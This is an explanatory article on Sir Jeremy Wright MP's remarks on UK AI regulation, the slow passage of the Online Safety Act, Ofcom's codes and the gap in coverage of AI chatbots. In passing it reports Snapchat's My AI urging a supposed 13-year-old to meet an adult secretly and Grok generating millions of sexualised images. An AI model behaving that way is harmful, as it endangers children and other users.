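# Jeremy Wright's parliamentary remarks on how the UK should regulate AI

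## Jeremy Wright and the UK's approach to AI regulation

Sir Jeremy Wright is the Conservative MP for Kenilworth and Southam, in Warwickshire, and a former Attorney General and Culture Secretary. Since 2023 he has told ministers that the UK needs to make rules for artificial intelligence early. His main evidence is the slow passage of the Online Safety Act 2023, which gives websites and apps legal duties to protect their users. Wright signed off the first policy paper for that law when he was a minister. His remarks on AI are few and mostly short. They consist of questions to ministers in Hansard (the official report of the UK Parliament), some interventions in debates and committees, and two columns in local newspapers. He made them all as a backbencher, first under a Conservative government and then under Labour.

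### Offices and early views on AI

Wright became an MP at the 2005 general election. According to *About Jeremy Wright*, a profile on the MP-tracking site TheyWorkForYou, he was Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, from 15 July 2014 to 9 July 2018. He was then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport until 24 July 2019. He returned to the front bench for four months in 2024 as Shadow Attorney General. His legal background shows in his later speeches, which often focus on the wording of a single subsection.

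After leaving the government, he chaired the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Digital Regulation and Responsibility from 2019 to 2024, according to his 2026 column for the Leamington Observer, *MP considers policy challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. They can publish reports and lobby ministers but have no formal powers.

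Wright set out his view of AI as a minister in 2019, at an industry conference during London Tech Week. In the speech, which the government published as *Jeremy Wright speaking at the AI Summit*, he named a strong skills base and clear ethical foundations as the two conditions for success. He listed spending on skills, including up to £13.5 million for 2,500 places on conversion courses in AI and data. He relied on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation for ethics. The Centre was a new government advisory body that was already reviewing online targeting and bias in algorithms. Microsoft had asked the week before for more guidance on facial recognition data, and Wright treated that as a question for the Centre. He also warned about deepfakes and state-sponsored disinformation, chiefly because they might put the public off new technology and slow its adoption.

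He did not propose a law on AI in the speech. The closest he came was citing the GDPR, the European data protection law, as an example of countries setting standards together. Yet in April of the same year he had published plans for a statutory duty of care on online platforms, so he was willing to legislate for technology companies when he thought the harm was clear. A critic could fairly point out that he asked for early AI rules only once it was no longer his job to write them. In his defence, ChatGPT was not released to the public until more than three years after the speech. His view of the technology has also changed. He told the conference in 2019 that no technology is "intrinsically good or harmful", but in the 2026 column he described generative AI as something that "could be dangerous in itself".

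### The sector-led approach

The policy that Wright has been pressing ministers about began in July 2022. In a written statement, Hansard's *AI* (2022), the Conservative government announced a "pro-innovation" approach and promised a white paper, a document that sets out policy and often comes before a bill. It appeared in March 2023. Ministers proposed no general AI law and no new AI regulator. They set out five principles and asked existing regulators to apply them, each in its own field:

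- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

MPs gave some examples of how this sector-led approach would work when they debated AI on 29 June 2023, in a transcript on the website Street Guide titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, thought the medicines regulator was the right body to start with for AI in drug discovery, because it already supervises clinical trials and knows the field. Matt Warman, a former minister, similarly said that an employer who discriminates in hiring breaks the law whether or not software made the choice. Paul Scully, the minister replying, said that a central team in government would support the regulators, and that the principles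 described outcomes so that the framework could adapt to unforeseen risks.

The objections in that debate were about gaps and timing. Dawn Butler, a Labour member of Clark's committee, said she had at first found it reasonable to extend existing laws but had changed her mind after hearing the committee's evidence. Alex Davies-Jones, speaking for Labour, summed up the government's "test and learn" method as "hurt first, fix later" and asked about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. These models are a weak spot in the plan because, unlike a medical device, a model that both drafts contracts and gives health advice has no obvious regulator, and the company that built it may fall outside every regulator's remit.

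The five principles would at first have no legal force. After a trial period, and when Parliament had time, the government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them. Regulators would then have had to consider the principles properly, but could still have decided that something else mattered more. The duty would not have bound the companies that make or sell AI. It would have been a modest step towards statutory regulation (rules that rest on an Act of Parliament and can be enforced in law), but it was not in place when the Conservatives lost office in July 2024.

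Ministers defended the arrangement by distinguishing regulation from legislation. Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, did so when she answered Wright in June 2023 (*Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023, republished from Hansard by Parallel Parliament). Michelle Donelan, who held the post before and after her, made the same distinction in April 2024. The distinction is sound insofar as regulators can already use the powers that older Acts give them, but it does not help where those powers are insufficient.

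### An AI bill, promised and postponed

The King's Speech of November 2023, which listed the government's bills for the coming session, contained no AI bill. When Donelan next came before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Clark raised the omission and asked whether to expect a bill that session. According to Street Guide's *AI* (2024), Donelan promised the Commons on 17 April 2024 that she would not "rush to legislate" and produce an out-of-date law, but said the UK would legislate eventually, as every country would.

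Backbenchers tried to move faster. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an AI Regulation Bill in the Lords in 2023. It did not become law, and in February 2026 Holmes was still asking, in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused" Act.

Labour had come to power in 2024 with a narrower promise, "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful models. A written answer published by the UK Parliament under *Artificial Intelligence* shows what ministers had in mind in the first part of their term. Their proposals would build on voluntary commitments that companies had made at summits in Bletchley Park and Seoul, and would make permanent the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. (Ministers later renamed it the AI Security Institute.)

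The government kept delaying the bill. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that on 25 June 2025 an MP asked when the proposals would come, and the minister Chris Bryant replied that the government would introduce them as soon as it had some. Three weeks later his colleague Feryal Clark wrote, in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". In practice this means the rules fall mainly on the bank, hospital or employer using a system, and much less on the developer. The Conservatives had proposed a similar approach in 2023.

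By December 2025 ministers would no longer commit to a bill. In a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, asked for a timetable and for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to "speculate on legislation" and pointed to the data protection, equality and competition laws that already cover many uses of AI. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, reminded him of the manifesto pledge and said the Technology Secretary had recently suggested to a committee that there would be no generally applicable AI law in this Parliament. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs that committee, put it less firmly, saying the Technology Secretary would legislate where she saw a need but had not committed to an AI bill.

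Narayan gave much the same answers in May 2026, in questions reproduced by Westminster Brief. This time Dodds cited a specific case, saying that the AI Security Institute's testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that many of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. His reply addressed punishment more than prevention, which Dodds had asked about. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", Narayan talked about progress on the government's AI growth plan.

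Parliament has legislated on AI piecemeal. Narayan told MPs in May that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers power to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, and he had spoken in December of a new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse. The King's Speech of 2026 mentioned AI only in passing, as part of a growth agenda, according to the online safety charity SWGfL. In a Lords debate on 4 June, recorded on Parallel Parliament (2026), the minister focused on the UK's work through the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the OECD. On 16 July 2026 the Lords heard that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill". A minister described it, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as a way to make the regulatory environment drive growth. As of that date the UK had no general AI Act, and the government had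 not introduced a bill to create one.

### The dates of the Online Safety Act

Wright's argument about AI rests on the timetable of the Online Safety Act. He published the Online Harms White Paper in April 2019 and left the department that July. The Act became law in October 2023, four and a half years after the white paper. Many ministers handled it in between, and Wright joked in November 2024 that it was harder to find a Conservative minister who had never been responsible for it than one who had.

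The Act took effect in stages. In February 2025 Feryal Clark told MPs what the next stages were, in a debate included in Parallel Parliament's collection of Wright's contributions, which is titled *Community Theatre* (2025) after its first item. Platforms had until 16 March 2025 to assess the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could enforce the related duties from the next day. The child safety duties were due by that summer. In his 2026 column Wright noted that key duties were still being phased in, which puts the time from white paper to full effect at about seven years.

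### Wright's remarks on AI, by date

Wright speaks about online safety far more often than about AI, and his remarks on the two are easily confused. On 29 April 2026, for example, he asked the Prime Minister whether new limits on young people's use of social media might give platforms an excuse to do less. Wright did not mention AI, but Keir Starmer brought up Grok and chatbots in his reply (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Wright's speeches of 26 November 2024 and 4 February 2025 also deal only with the Online Safety Act.

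Wright did not speak in the AI debates of 29 June 2023 and 10 December 2025, or in the exchange on AI regulation of 17 April 2024. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Wright*, an online index, lists 351 contributions by him in the Parliament elected in 2024, including some duplicates. None of the 20 most recent, from 23 April to 3 June 2026, is about AI; many concern the release of government papers on Lord Mandelson. Because he has made so many contributions, the list below may well miss a passing reference.

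- 2019, ministerial speech outside Parliament: skills and ethics as the foundations for AI.
- 14 June 2023, chamber question: the case for regulating AI swiftly, put to Chloe Smith.
- 10 November 2023, newspaper column: the urgency of AI rules after the Bletchley Park summit, in Kenilworth Nub News under the byline of James Smith (2023), *Sir Jeremy Wright*.
- 12 February 2025, chamber question: creative work as training data for AI, on Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025).
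- 12 February 2025, debate: two interventions on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, about scientific research and parliamentary scrutiny, neither of which names AI.
- 26 February 2025, debate: speeches on the Online Safety Act in Westminster Hall, with two brief references to AI.
- 26 February 2025, committee: questions to witnesses at the Speaker's Conference about the effects of AI and about watermarking, both indexed by Beyond the Vote.
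- 12 January 2026, chamber question: X's AI tools and Ofcom's power to act urgently, on Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026).
- 2026, newspaper column: speed and care in AI policy, in the Leamington Observer.

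## When to legislate: his case for acting before the technology matures

### The exchange of 14 June 2023

Wright first put his case for early AI rules to ministers in the Commons on 14 June 2023. That day, Alan Brown, an SNP MP, asked Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, whether she planned to legislate on AI. According to Parallel Parliament, she replied that the government would regulate through a flexible framework built on its five principles and anticipated a statutory duty on regulators "in time". Brown then raised the case of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which had encouraged a journalist posing as a 13-year-old girl to meet a 35-year-old man and suggested ways to hide the meeting from her parents. Smith told him that the Online Safety Bill, which became law four months later, included AI in its scope.

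Wright then asked Smith to agree that AI regulation had a significant international dimension, and he congratulated her and the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, on presenting the UK as a global leader in it. He also asked her to agree that the lesson of the Online Safety Bill was that "we must regulate swiftly", and not wait for the technology to develop before trying to "retrofit" rules on to it.

Smith agreed that the UK should lead internationally and pointed to the government's coming summit on AI safety. She said she could understand Wright's argument about retrofitting but drew attention to "the distinction between regulation and legislation". The government intended to use its established regulators, which would keep its approach flexible. The exchange ended there because a backbencher called in this way normally gets only one question. Wright had asked for swift regulation without saying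 that it needed an Act, which made Smith's answer easier to give.

Later in the same session Lucy Powell, for Labour, used the bill against the government, calling it "hardly an advert for speedy action".

### Regulation without an Act

A regulator with powers under an existing Act can issue guidance on AI or open an investigation without waiting for Parliament, so Smith's route could even have been faster. But the government had already conceded that this route might not be enough. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers said one purpose of the planned "due regard" duty was to give regulators a stronger mandate. Smith had mentioned this duty to Brown a few minutes before answering Wright. She and Wright therefore disagreed more about when to legislate than about whether to do so.

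Ministers wrote that they would not introduce the duty if their monitoring showed that the principles were working without it. Such evidence would have been a good answer to Wright.

On 19 July 2023 Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, read the commitment back to Smith and asked for a bill in the next session, because the coming King's Speech would be the last opportunity until 2025. Smith confirmed the plan but said she could not commit to the contents of the speech, according to Parallel Parliament. In December Clark asked Donelan, by then back in the post, why the government was not following the plan through. She said that "eventually we will have to get to that point" and that the key was timing, and she did not claim the duty had become unnecessary (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

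Some of the best evidence for Smith's position came from Sarah Munby, the department's Permanent Secretary. She said at that hearing that some regulators had first thought they needed new powers but had changed their minds as they built up expertise. Data protection law, for example, already required fairness, and companies needed guidance on how to comply when their systems were more sophisticated. An Act would add little in such cases. But nobody outside government could check how common these cases were, because the department had not published an analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers. Donelan said it had not carried one out as formally as Clark was suggesting.

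### The King's Speech of November 2023

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said on 26 October that the UK would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The Online Safety Act became law on the same day.

*The King's Speech 2023* (2023) followed on 7 November. In it, the government promised to lead international discussions on safe AI, encourage innovation in machine learning, introduce a legal framework for self-driving vehicles and bring forward a bill on London's pedicabs. It made no promise about the duty for regulators.

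Wright responded three days later in a Kenilworth Nub News column that carries James Smith's byline. He gave Sunak "huge credit" for the Bletchley Park summit, which had produced commitments on testing AI models. But he found it "slightly odd" that the King's Speech contained no specific commitment to regulate AI. He thought the speech, almost certainly the last before a general election, should mix the urgent with the important, and he wrote that AI was "surely both".

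Clark had made the same complaint two days earlier, in stronger terms. In a statement published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), he called the omission disappointing and repeated his committee's request for a short bill on regulators' duties. He worried mainly that the EU and the US would set the international standard before the UK did. Wright concentrated on why the government should start soon and did not say what a bill should contain. The column gives the reasons he had no time to give in June: rules are harder to add later, clear law can help innovators, and good law takes a long time to write.

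### Why rules might be harder to add later

Wright argued that developers can take account of the "rules of the road" if they know them while a technology is still developing. He did not explain why this becomes harder later, but social media suggests some reasons. By 2019 the largest platforms had billions of users and an income that depended on holding their attention, so a duty to redesign the service threatened an established business. Luke Evans, another Conservative MP, told the Commons on 9 November 2023 that the public had gained access to the web in 1993 and that the world was still working out how to regulate it thirty years later.

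In the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan answered this line of argument by saying that the government had to understand the risks better before it introduced "long-term fixed solutions". She and Wright were each describing half of a problem that the British academic David Collingridge set out in 1980. A government can still steer a technology when it is young but does not know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is much harder to change.

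Sunak and Donelan were right that Parliament cannot write good technical limits for systems that nobody understands. But it can pass other kinds of law. For example, it could require a company to let the government test a model before release without knowing what the tests would find. The government wanted such testing and had secured it by voluntary agreement. Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, asked Donelan how she would make a new company join the agreement and what would happen if a member stopped cooperating. She answered by stressing how much the agreement had achieved.

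As a minister, Wright said in the April 2019 press release *UK to introduce world first online safety laws* that "the era of self-regulation for online companies is over" and that companies had applied voluntary measures inconsistently. He was gentler with AI companies in 2023. He accepted that the summit had shown the value of encouraging good behaviour, and said only that he doubted the government could avoid a clearer framework for long.

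The Online Safety Act, which Wright cited as a warning about retrofitting, also provides some evidence against him, because ministers are preparing to retrofit it for chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the bill was going through Parliament. Despite what Smith had told Brown about the Act's scope, the Commons science committee found it "already out of date" on generative AI in July 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). In April 2026 Parliament passed two Acts, and the government is likely to use their powers to bring chatbots more firmly under the online safety rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

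This weakens his premise but does not defeat it. The Act came late for social media, but it was designed too early to deal properly with chatbots. Ministers can now extend it through secondary legislation, which is usually much quicker than passing a new Act, and a regulator is already in place to enforce the changes. An early AI law would probably need similar amendments, but if Parliament had written it in general terms, amending it might still be easier than creating a law from nothing.

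### Whether clear law helps innovators

Wright's claim that law can assist innovation applies to "balanced and effective" legislation in a field where innovators can see that some regulation is inevitable. A company in such a field can plan around rules it knows, but it may put off an investment or design a product badly if it has to guess what they will be.

The government accepted a good part of this. In the white paper, ministers said they were concerned by industry feedback that the absence of cross-cutting AI rules created uncertainty and could stifle innovation. In the 2023 King's Speech, they also proposed a new legal framework for self-driving vehicles to support the industry's "safe commercial development". But they objected to new "rigid and onerous" requirements, which they warned in the white paper could hold AI back. Donelan told Clark's committee that some EU member states had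 deep concerns about the EU's AI Act for this reason.

Clark asked Donelan how a one-clause bill would stifle innovation if it only required regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles. She did not say how. She said regulators already had to follow the law and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone. This may have been a sensible point about the use of parliamentary time, but it did not show that the duty would do any harm.

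Donelan also told the Commons and the committee that the UK would have to legislate eventually. An AI company could conclude that a law was coming, but not when or what it would require. Wright's argument applies most clearly to that situation. It is less convincing about how soon an Act would remove the uncertainty. If Parliament leaves the detail to a regulator, companies may wait years for it after the Act passes, and those that prepare early may have to pay again when the rules change.

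### Nine generations of models

Wright also argues that Parliament needs to be involved early because legislation of this kind "takes a long time to get right". Donelan agreed that legislation was slow, but gave that as the government's reason for choosing an agreement on testing instead. She told Rodda that a bill would have taken about a year, and the next set of models would come out within six months.

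Wright's own law took much longer than a year. He presented the white paper to the Commons on 8 April 2019 (Hansard, *Online Harms White Paper*, 2019), and the Act received Royal Assent 54 months later, on 26 October 2023. If a new set of models came out every six months, nine sets would have appeared in that time.

The figure is only an illustration. Donelan was talking about one set of releases and did not say that the pace would continue. Her year referred to the passage of a bill, whereas Wright counted his 54 months from the first policy paper he signed. The Online Safety Bill did not enter Parliament until March 2022, about 35 months into that period, and Parliament took the other 19. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Online Safety Bill receives Royal Assent* traces the debate back to government policy papers of October 2017, which would make the count six years, or twelve sets of models.

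Donelan's timing argument supports doing something faster than a bill, but it doesn't justify not starting one, because the government could have tested models by agreement while it was drafting. The argument also applies equally well to every later year. If new models always arrive before Parliament can finish, waiting will not solve the problem, yet she accepted that a law would eventually be necessary.

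The 54 months that the Online Safety Act took support Wright on one point, which is that a delay in starting work on a law delays the law by just as long. At that pace, work that began with his question in June 2023 would produce an Act in December 2027, while work that began in July 2026 would produce one in January 2031.

Starting early does not shorten the process, so the people who write the first policy paper will still be thinking of models that are nine sets old when the Act passes. This delay is a serious argument against using an Act for rules about particular capabilities or technical thresholds, and ministers were right to look for something quicker. It matters much less for a general duty to assess risks or to test a model before release, because the duty can stay the same while the models change. Clark's one-clause bill would also have reduced the delay, since there was so little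 to draft.

So the example helps Wright's case only if he wanted framework legislation, meaning an Act that sets duties and powers and leaves much of the detail to a regulator or minister. He wrote in 2023 of "regulatory principles", which suggests he did, but he did not describe the Act he had in mind.

### The column of July 2026

Wright returned to the subject in a Leamington Observer column from early or mid July 2026. The column is undated, but he mentions meeting experts at Evidence Week in Parliament from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative who work on the UK's access to frontier AI. Wymes (2026), in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, describes the Initiative's briefings on that topic at the event. The programme began on 6 July, according to w4mp's *Evidence Week 2026* (2026), a notice for parliamentary staff, and the column was online by 14 July.

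Wright describes a tension between moving fast enough to compete and moving carefully enough to get the fundamentals right. He argues that generative AI is unlike most regulatory problems because it could be dangerous in itself, not only in the wrong hands. This could be a strong argument for early legislation, because rules for a model that is dangerous in itself need to reach its developer, preferably before release, whereas the government could address misuse by concentrating on the people and organisations using AI. Wright does not take the argument that far. He calls regulation "a series of judgement calls" on safety, copyright and the division of power between the state and developers, and says that cautious and optimistic views of AI both deserve attention.

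Wright is firmer about speed. He writes that AI regulation "cannot afford so slow a path" as the Online Safety Act, which by his count took nearly seven years. But he sees a risk in overreach as well as in inaction. He says the Act also taught a lesson about taking care over detail, and he warns against "rushing to legislate for its own sake".

In his new column, Wright warns against rushing, in much the same words that Sunak and Donelan used in 2023, when he was pressing them to move. He now gives more weight to the harm that a bad law could do, but he has not fully come round to their view. He still thinks the pace of the Online Safety Act would be too slow for AI. He had already written in 2023 that such laws take a long time to get right, and gave that as a reason to begin.

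He also asks for less than he did in 2023, when he criticised a government of his own party for leaving AI regulation out of the King's Speech. He does not mention that by July 2026 Labour had gone two years without introducing the law on the most powerful models that it had said it would seek in *The King's Speech 2024* (2024). He also does not repeat his arguments about retrofitting or about clear law helping innovators. A short notice for Safer Internet Day in February 2026, on his website beside *My thoughts key challenges ahead 2026*, is similarly general and says that AI "must be introduced safely and securely". A minister with no plans for a bill could agree with nearly all of this. Getting the detail right takes time, and the column does not say which part of the seven years he would cut.

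On 8 July 2026 Liz Kendall, Labour's Technology Secretary, told MPs that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and that this was "just not good enough", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She said AI chatbots were not really around when debate on the Act began. She noted that MPs vote on a Finance Bill every year and said Parliament should discuss how to keep technology law up to date. Emily Darlington, the Labour MP questioning her, mentioned suggestions for a standing committee. Kendall was open to ideas but did not want to give ministers "Henry VIII powers", which would let them change Acts with little parliamentary scrutiny.

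Kendall was answering a question about online safety and did not promise an AI bill. But regular updates to the law would address the weakness in Wright's case that starting early does not. They would also make early legislation less risky, because Parliament could correct a mistake within a year or two.

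## Regulators and Parliament: his lessons from the Online Safety Act

Wright opened a debate on the Online Safety Act in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on 26 February 2025. He argued that a law Parliament passes in good time can still disappoint if the regulator uses it cautiously. According to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), he praised Ofcom's expertise and still thought it the right regulator, but said it seemed unwilling to use all the tools the Act gave it. He spoke almost entirely about online safety and mentioned AI only twice, both times while discussing how Parliament should oversee regulators.

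### How the Act works

Wright said that Parliament had chosen framework legislation because online safety was both complex and fast-moving. Companies would notice new harms on their own services before MPs or Ofcom did, so the Act makes them look for those harms. For a service that children may use, it works as follows:

1. The company assesses the risks to children on its service, taking account of a list of matters in section 11.
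2. Section 12 requires it to take proportionate measures against the risks it has identified. With limited exceptions, it has no duty to act on a risk that its assessment leaves out.
3. Ofcom publishes a code of practice, which lists measures a company can take to meet its duties.
4. A company that takes those measures counts as having met the duty, so Ofcom cannot penalise it. This protection is the safe harbour.

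The safe harbour gives companies certainty, but it also means the code can matter more in practice than the Act. Wright expected companies to do what the code listed and little else. Gregor Poynton, a Labour MP, said the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images, had warned that platforms could end up "compliant on paper but ineffective in practice".

### Harmful content and harmful design

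Wright said his conversations with Ofcom suggested that the regulator believed it could act only on harm from individual pieces of bad content. He thought section 11(6) of the Act went further, because it requires companies to consider features that affect how much children use a service, such as "a feature that enables content to play automatically".

Suppose a video app starts a new clip whenever the last one ends, and a 12-year-old watches for three hours. Each clip might be harmless. On Wright's reading, the company must still assess whether autoplay keeps children watching longer and whether that puts them at greater risk, for example by leading them from innocent videos to darker ones. If so, it must take a proportionate step, such as switching autoplay off for children. But if Ofcom's code deals only with harmful clips, the company can remove those, leave autoplay on and keep its safe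 harbour.

The history of the bill supports his reading. Ministers added the words about how much children use a service in September 2023, as a compromise with Baroness Kidron, a peer who had campaigned for broader wording. In the Commons debate on the change (included in Parallel Parliament's collection of his contributions), Wright said the new words seemed to cover "design-related addiction". But he noticed that ministers had put design into the duty to assess risks without repeating it in the duty to reduce them. He believed the first duty led to the second and asked the minister, Paul Scully, to confirm this. Scully agreed with Wright in general terms but did not address this point. A cautious regulator could take the omission as a reason to read the Act narrowly.

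Feryal Clark, the minister who replied to Wright in 2025, said that Ofcom's draft children's codes already included measures on harmful algorithms. She had told MPs the previous November that companies would have to filter the most harmful content out of children's feeds. Ofcom was therefore addressing design to some extent, but a filter for harmful content would not stop a child from watching three hours of harmless clips.

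### Proof that a measure works

Wright also objected to how Ofcom judged whether a safety measure was proportionate. He said Ofcom wanted substantial evidence that a measure worked before recommending it, a requirement he could not find in the Act. Section 13 refers to the findings of a company's risk assessment and to the company's size and capacity, and schedule 4 says that the measures in a code must be clear, proportionate and technically feasible. He accepted that Ofcom should not ask a small company to ruin itself for a marginal gain, but he thought an expensive measure could be justified if it made children much safer.

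He was concerned that evidence of effectiveness exists only for measures that have already been in use for some time. If Ofcom recommends only those measures, it sets the standard at current best practice. A company that tries something new gets no protection for it, and some companies might even drop measures they already take because the code leaves them out.

He overstated this a little, since evidence can also come from a pilot or an academic experiment. Requiring some evidence is also sensible, because a measure that fails still costs money and may intrude on users' privacy. But a strict requirement would leave Ofcom waiting for companies to volunteer improvements, and Parliament had passed the Act because it did not trust them to do so.

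Civil society groups shared his complaints. Their joint briefing for the debate, 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), said that Ofcom's codes would leave children exposed to harm and asked for safety to be part of a service's design.

### Judicial review and the first revisions

Clark's main defence was that consulting again would cause more delay, and that the fastest way to protect children was to bring the Act into force. According to Parallel Parliament, she said Ofcom had consulted for so long in order to make the codes "as proofed against judicial review as possible". (In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully.) She said Ofcom would revise the codes and would start consulting on further measures that spring.

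Monica Harding, a Liberal Democrat, replied that Ofcom should be protecting vulnerable users instead of protecting its codes from the courts. Wright agreed and wanted everyone to be "a tad braver". As a former Law Officer, he thought nobody could make the codes safe from legal challenge, because the platforms had every incentive to sue.

Clark's point about the courts supports Ofcom's caution over design better than its demand for evidence. Whether section 11 covers autoplay is a question of law, and a court could strike down a measure if Ofcom had misread the Act. But how much evidence to ask for is largely a matter of judgement, and judges usually give a regulator more room there. When Wright interrupted Clark to ask whether the government accepted Ofcom's view of proportionality, she did not answer and moved on to another of his points. She later promised to write to him.

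Wright predicted that the first codes would "stand for years" before Ofcom revised them. Ofcom published the final children's codes on 24 April 2025 (Dawes (2025), in *Publication of Protection of Children Statement*) and opened a consultation on further measures on 30 June (Ofcom (2025), *Online Safety*). On 16 November 2026, the minister Ian Murray laid before Parliament changes to four codes and a new code on technology that looks for illegal content. Wright was therefore too pessimistic about when Ofcom would start work on revisions, but the changes came nearly 19 months after the final children's codes.

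The changes do more to stop child abuse images from spreading. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, says Ofcom now recommends technology to detect images nobody has identified before, and bans for users who share such material. Ofcom also wants companies to take illegal content out of children's recommended feeds. This measure affects the design of a service, but its purpose is again to remove content.

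The early results are disappointing. Nearly three-quarters of 11 to 17-year-olds told Ofcom they had seen harmful content online, little changed from before the rules, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The survey does not show that broader codes would have worked better, and the children's duties had been in force only about nine months. But 35% of children said they had seen harmful content while scrolling their feed, which suggests Wright was right to worry about how services choose what to show. The Act will not be fully in force until mid-2027, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026).

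### The rules on categories

On 4 February 2025, three weeks before the Westminster Hall debate, Wright accused ministers of giving up a power that Parliament had fought for. He was speaking in a Commons committee on regulations that set which services would be in category 1, the group with the most duties. He was not a member of the committee, so he could speak but not vote. The regulations set the threshold at 34 million UK users a month, or 7 million for services that recommend content. The Act covers more than 100,000 services, and Wright said Ofcom estimated that only 12 to 16 would qualify.

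Wright worried about small sites that specialise in suicide or self-harm. Baroness Morgan, a Conservative peer, had persuaded Parliament to change the bill so that a category 1 condition could concern a service's number of users "or" its functionality. Wright argued that the "or" would make no sense if every threshold had to depend on size. He also pointed out that the Act's only powers to protect adults from harmful but legal content apply to category 1 services.

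Clark replied that the Act required ministers to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads, and that Ofcom had found it spread more widely on services with more users. She said ministers therefore had no power to include small but risky sites. Those sites would still have duties on illegal content and child safety, and Ofcom had set up a taskforce to deal with them.

Clark's defence was not consistent. In the same sitting, recorded in Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1 ...) Regulations* (2025), she said that ministers could depart from Ofcom's advice but had chosen not to, partly because of the risk of unintended consequences. This suggests Wright was right that the law did not require ministers to put a number of users into every threshold. But Clark was also right that the Act required them to consider how content spreads, which is different from how dangerous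 it is, so a threshold based on harm alone might not have survived a legal challenge.

Clark also described proportionality at this sitting in terms of technical feasibility, the provider's size and capacity, and in some cases the risk of harm. She did not mention proof that a measure works, so her explanation was closer to Wright's reading than to the one he attributed to Ofcom.

The committee approved the regulations. A Conservative member suggested Clark might want to pause, because a former Attorney General could be right about the Act, but said the party would not oppose them.

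### A Joint Committee for digital regulation

Wright wanted Parliament itself to scrutinise digital regulation if neither Ofcom nor ministers would use the Online Safety Act as Parliament intended. He raised this with Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, in a debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 12 February 2025. He asked whether that bill and the Act, which both set a framework for regulators, strengthened the case for a new committee on digital regulation, perhaps a Joint Committee of MPs and peers.

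The transcript on Parallel Parliament confirms that Kyle was answering Wright when he called the question Wright's "second audition of the day". Earlier in the debate, Kyle had joked that Wright was volunteering for the committee that would examine the bill. Kyle said he was open-minded about a new committee but would follow the Leader of the House, the minister who manages Commons business. Wright did not mention AI in his question.

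He explained in Westminster Hall two weeks later that the Commons science committee already had plenty to do, and that Parliament had passed similar framework laws on digital markets and the media. The regulators had set up a joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, because their work overlapped. Wright said their need to cooperate would grow with "the pervasive development of artificial intelligence", and that Parliament should organise its own oversight along the same lines. Clark agreed that scrutiny mattered but said select committees were a matter for the House. She pointed to the existing committees and to a review of the Act that ministers must carry out two to five years after its main provisions take effect.

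Later events support his point about timing. In May 2025 a peer tabled a regret motion on the children's codes. Such motions let the Lords express disapproval without blocking anything. The Lords did not debate the motion until 30 October, according to Westminster Brief's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2025), although the child safety duties were due to take effect that summer. A permanent committee could have questioned Ofcom while the codes were still in draft.

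Ministerial responsibility for online safety can also move between departments. Liz Kendall answered MPs' questions about the Act as Technology Secretary in July 2026, but Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, announced the government's next steps for protecting children online that September (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). Most Commons select committees follow a single department, so a committee on digital regulation would be better able to keep following the subject when responsibility moves.

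Its powers would be limited, though. A select committee can question Ofcom and publish criticism, but it can't rewrite a code. Existing committees already do some of this work. On 3 November 2026, Wright appeared before a Lords committee examining whether the Act had worked as intended. The chair first asked the witnesses whether the Act could still achieve its original aims, as the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records.

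### The gap for AI chatbots

The Act covers some AI chatbots but not others. In Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the regulator says that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
- it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers
- it cannot generate pornographic content

Two chatbots could therefore give a child the same dangerous advice, and the Act might cover only the one that had searched the web.

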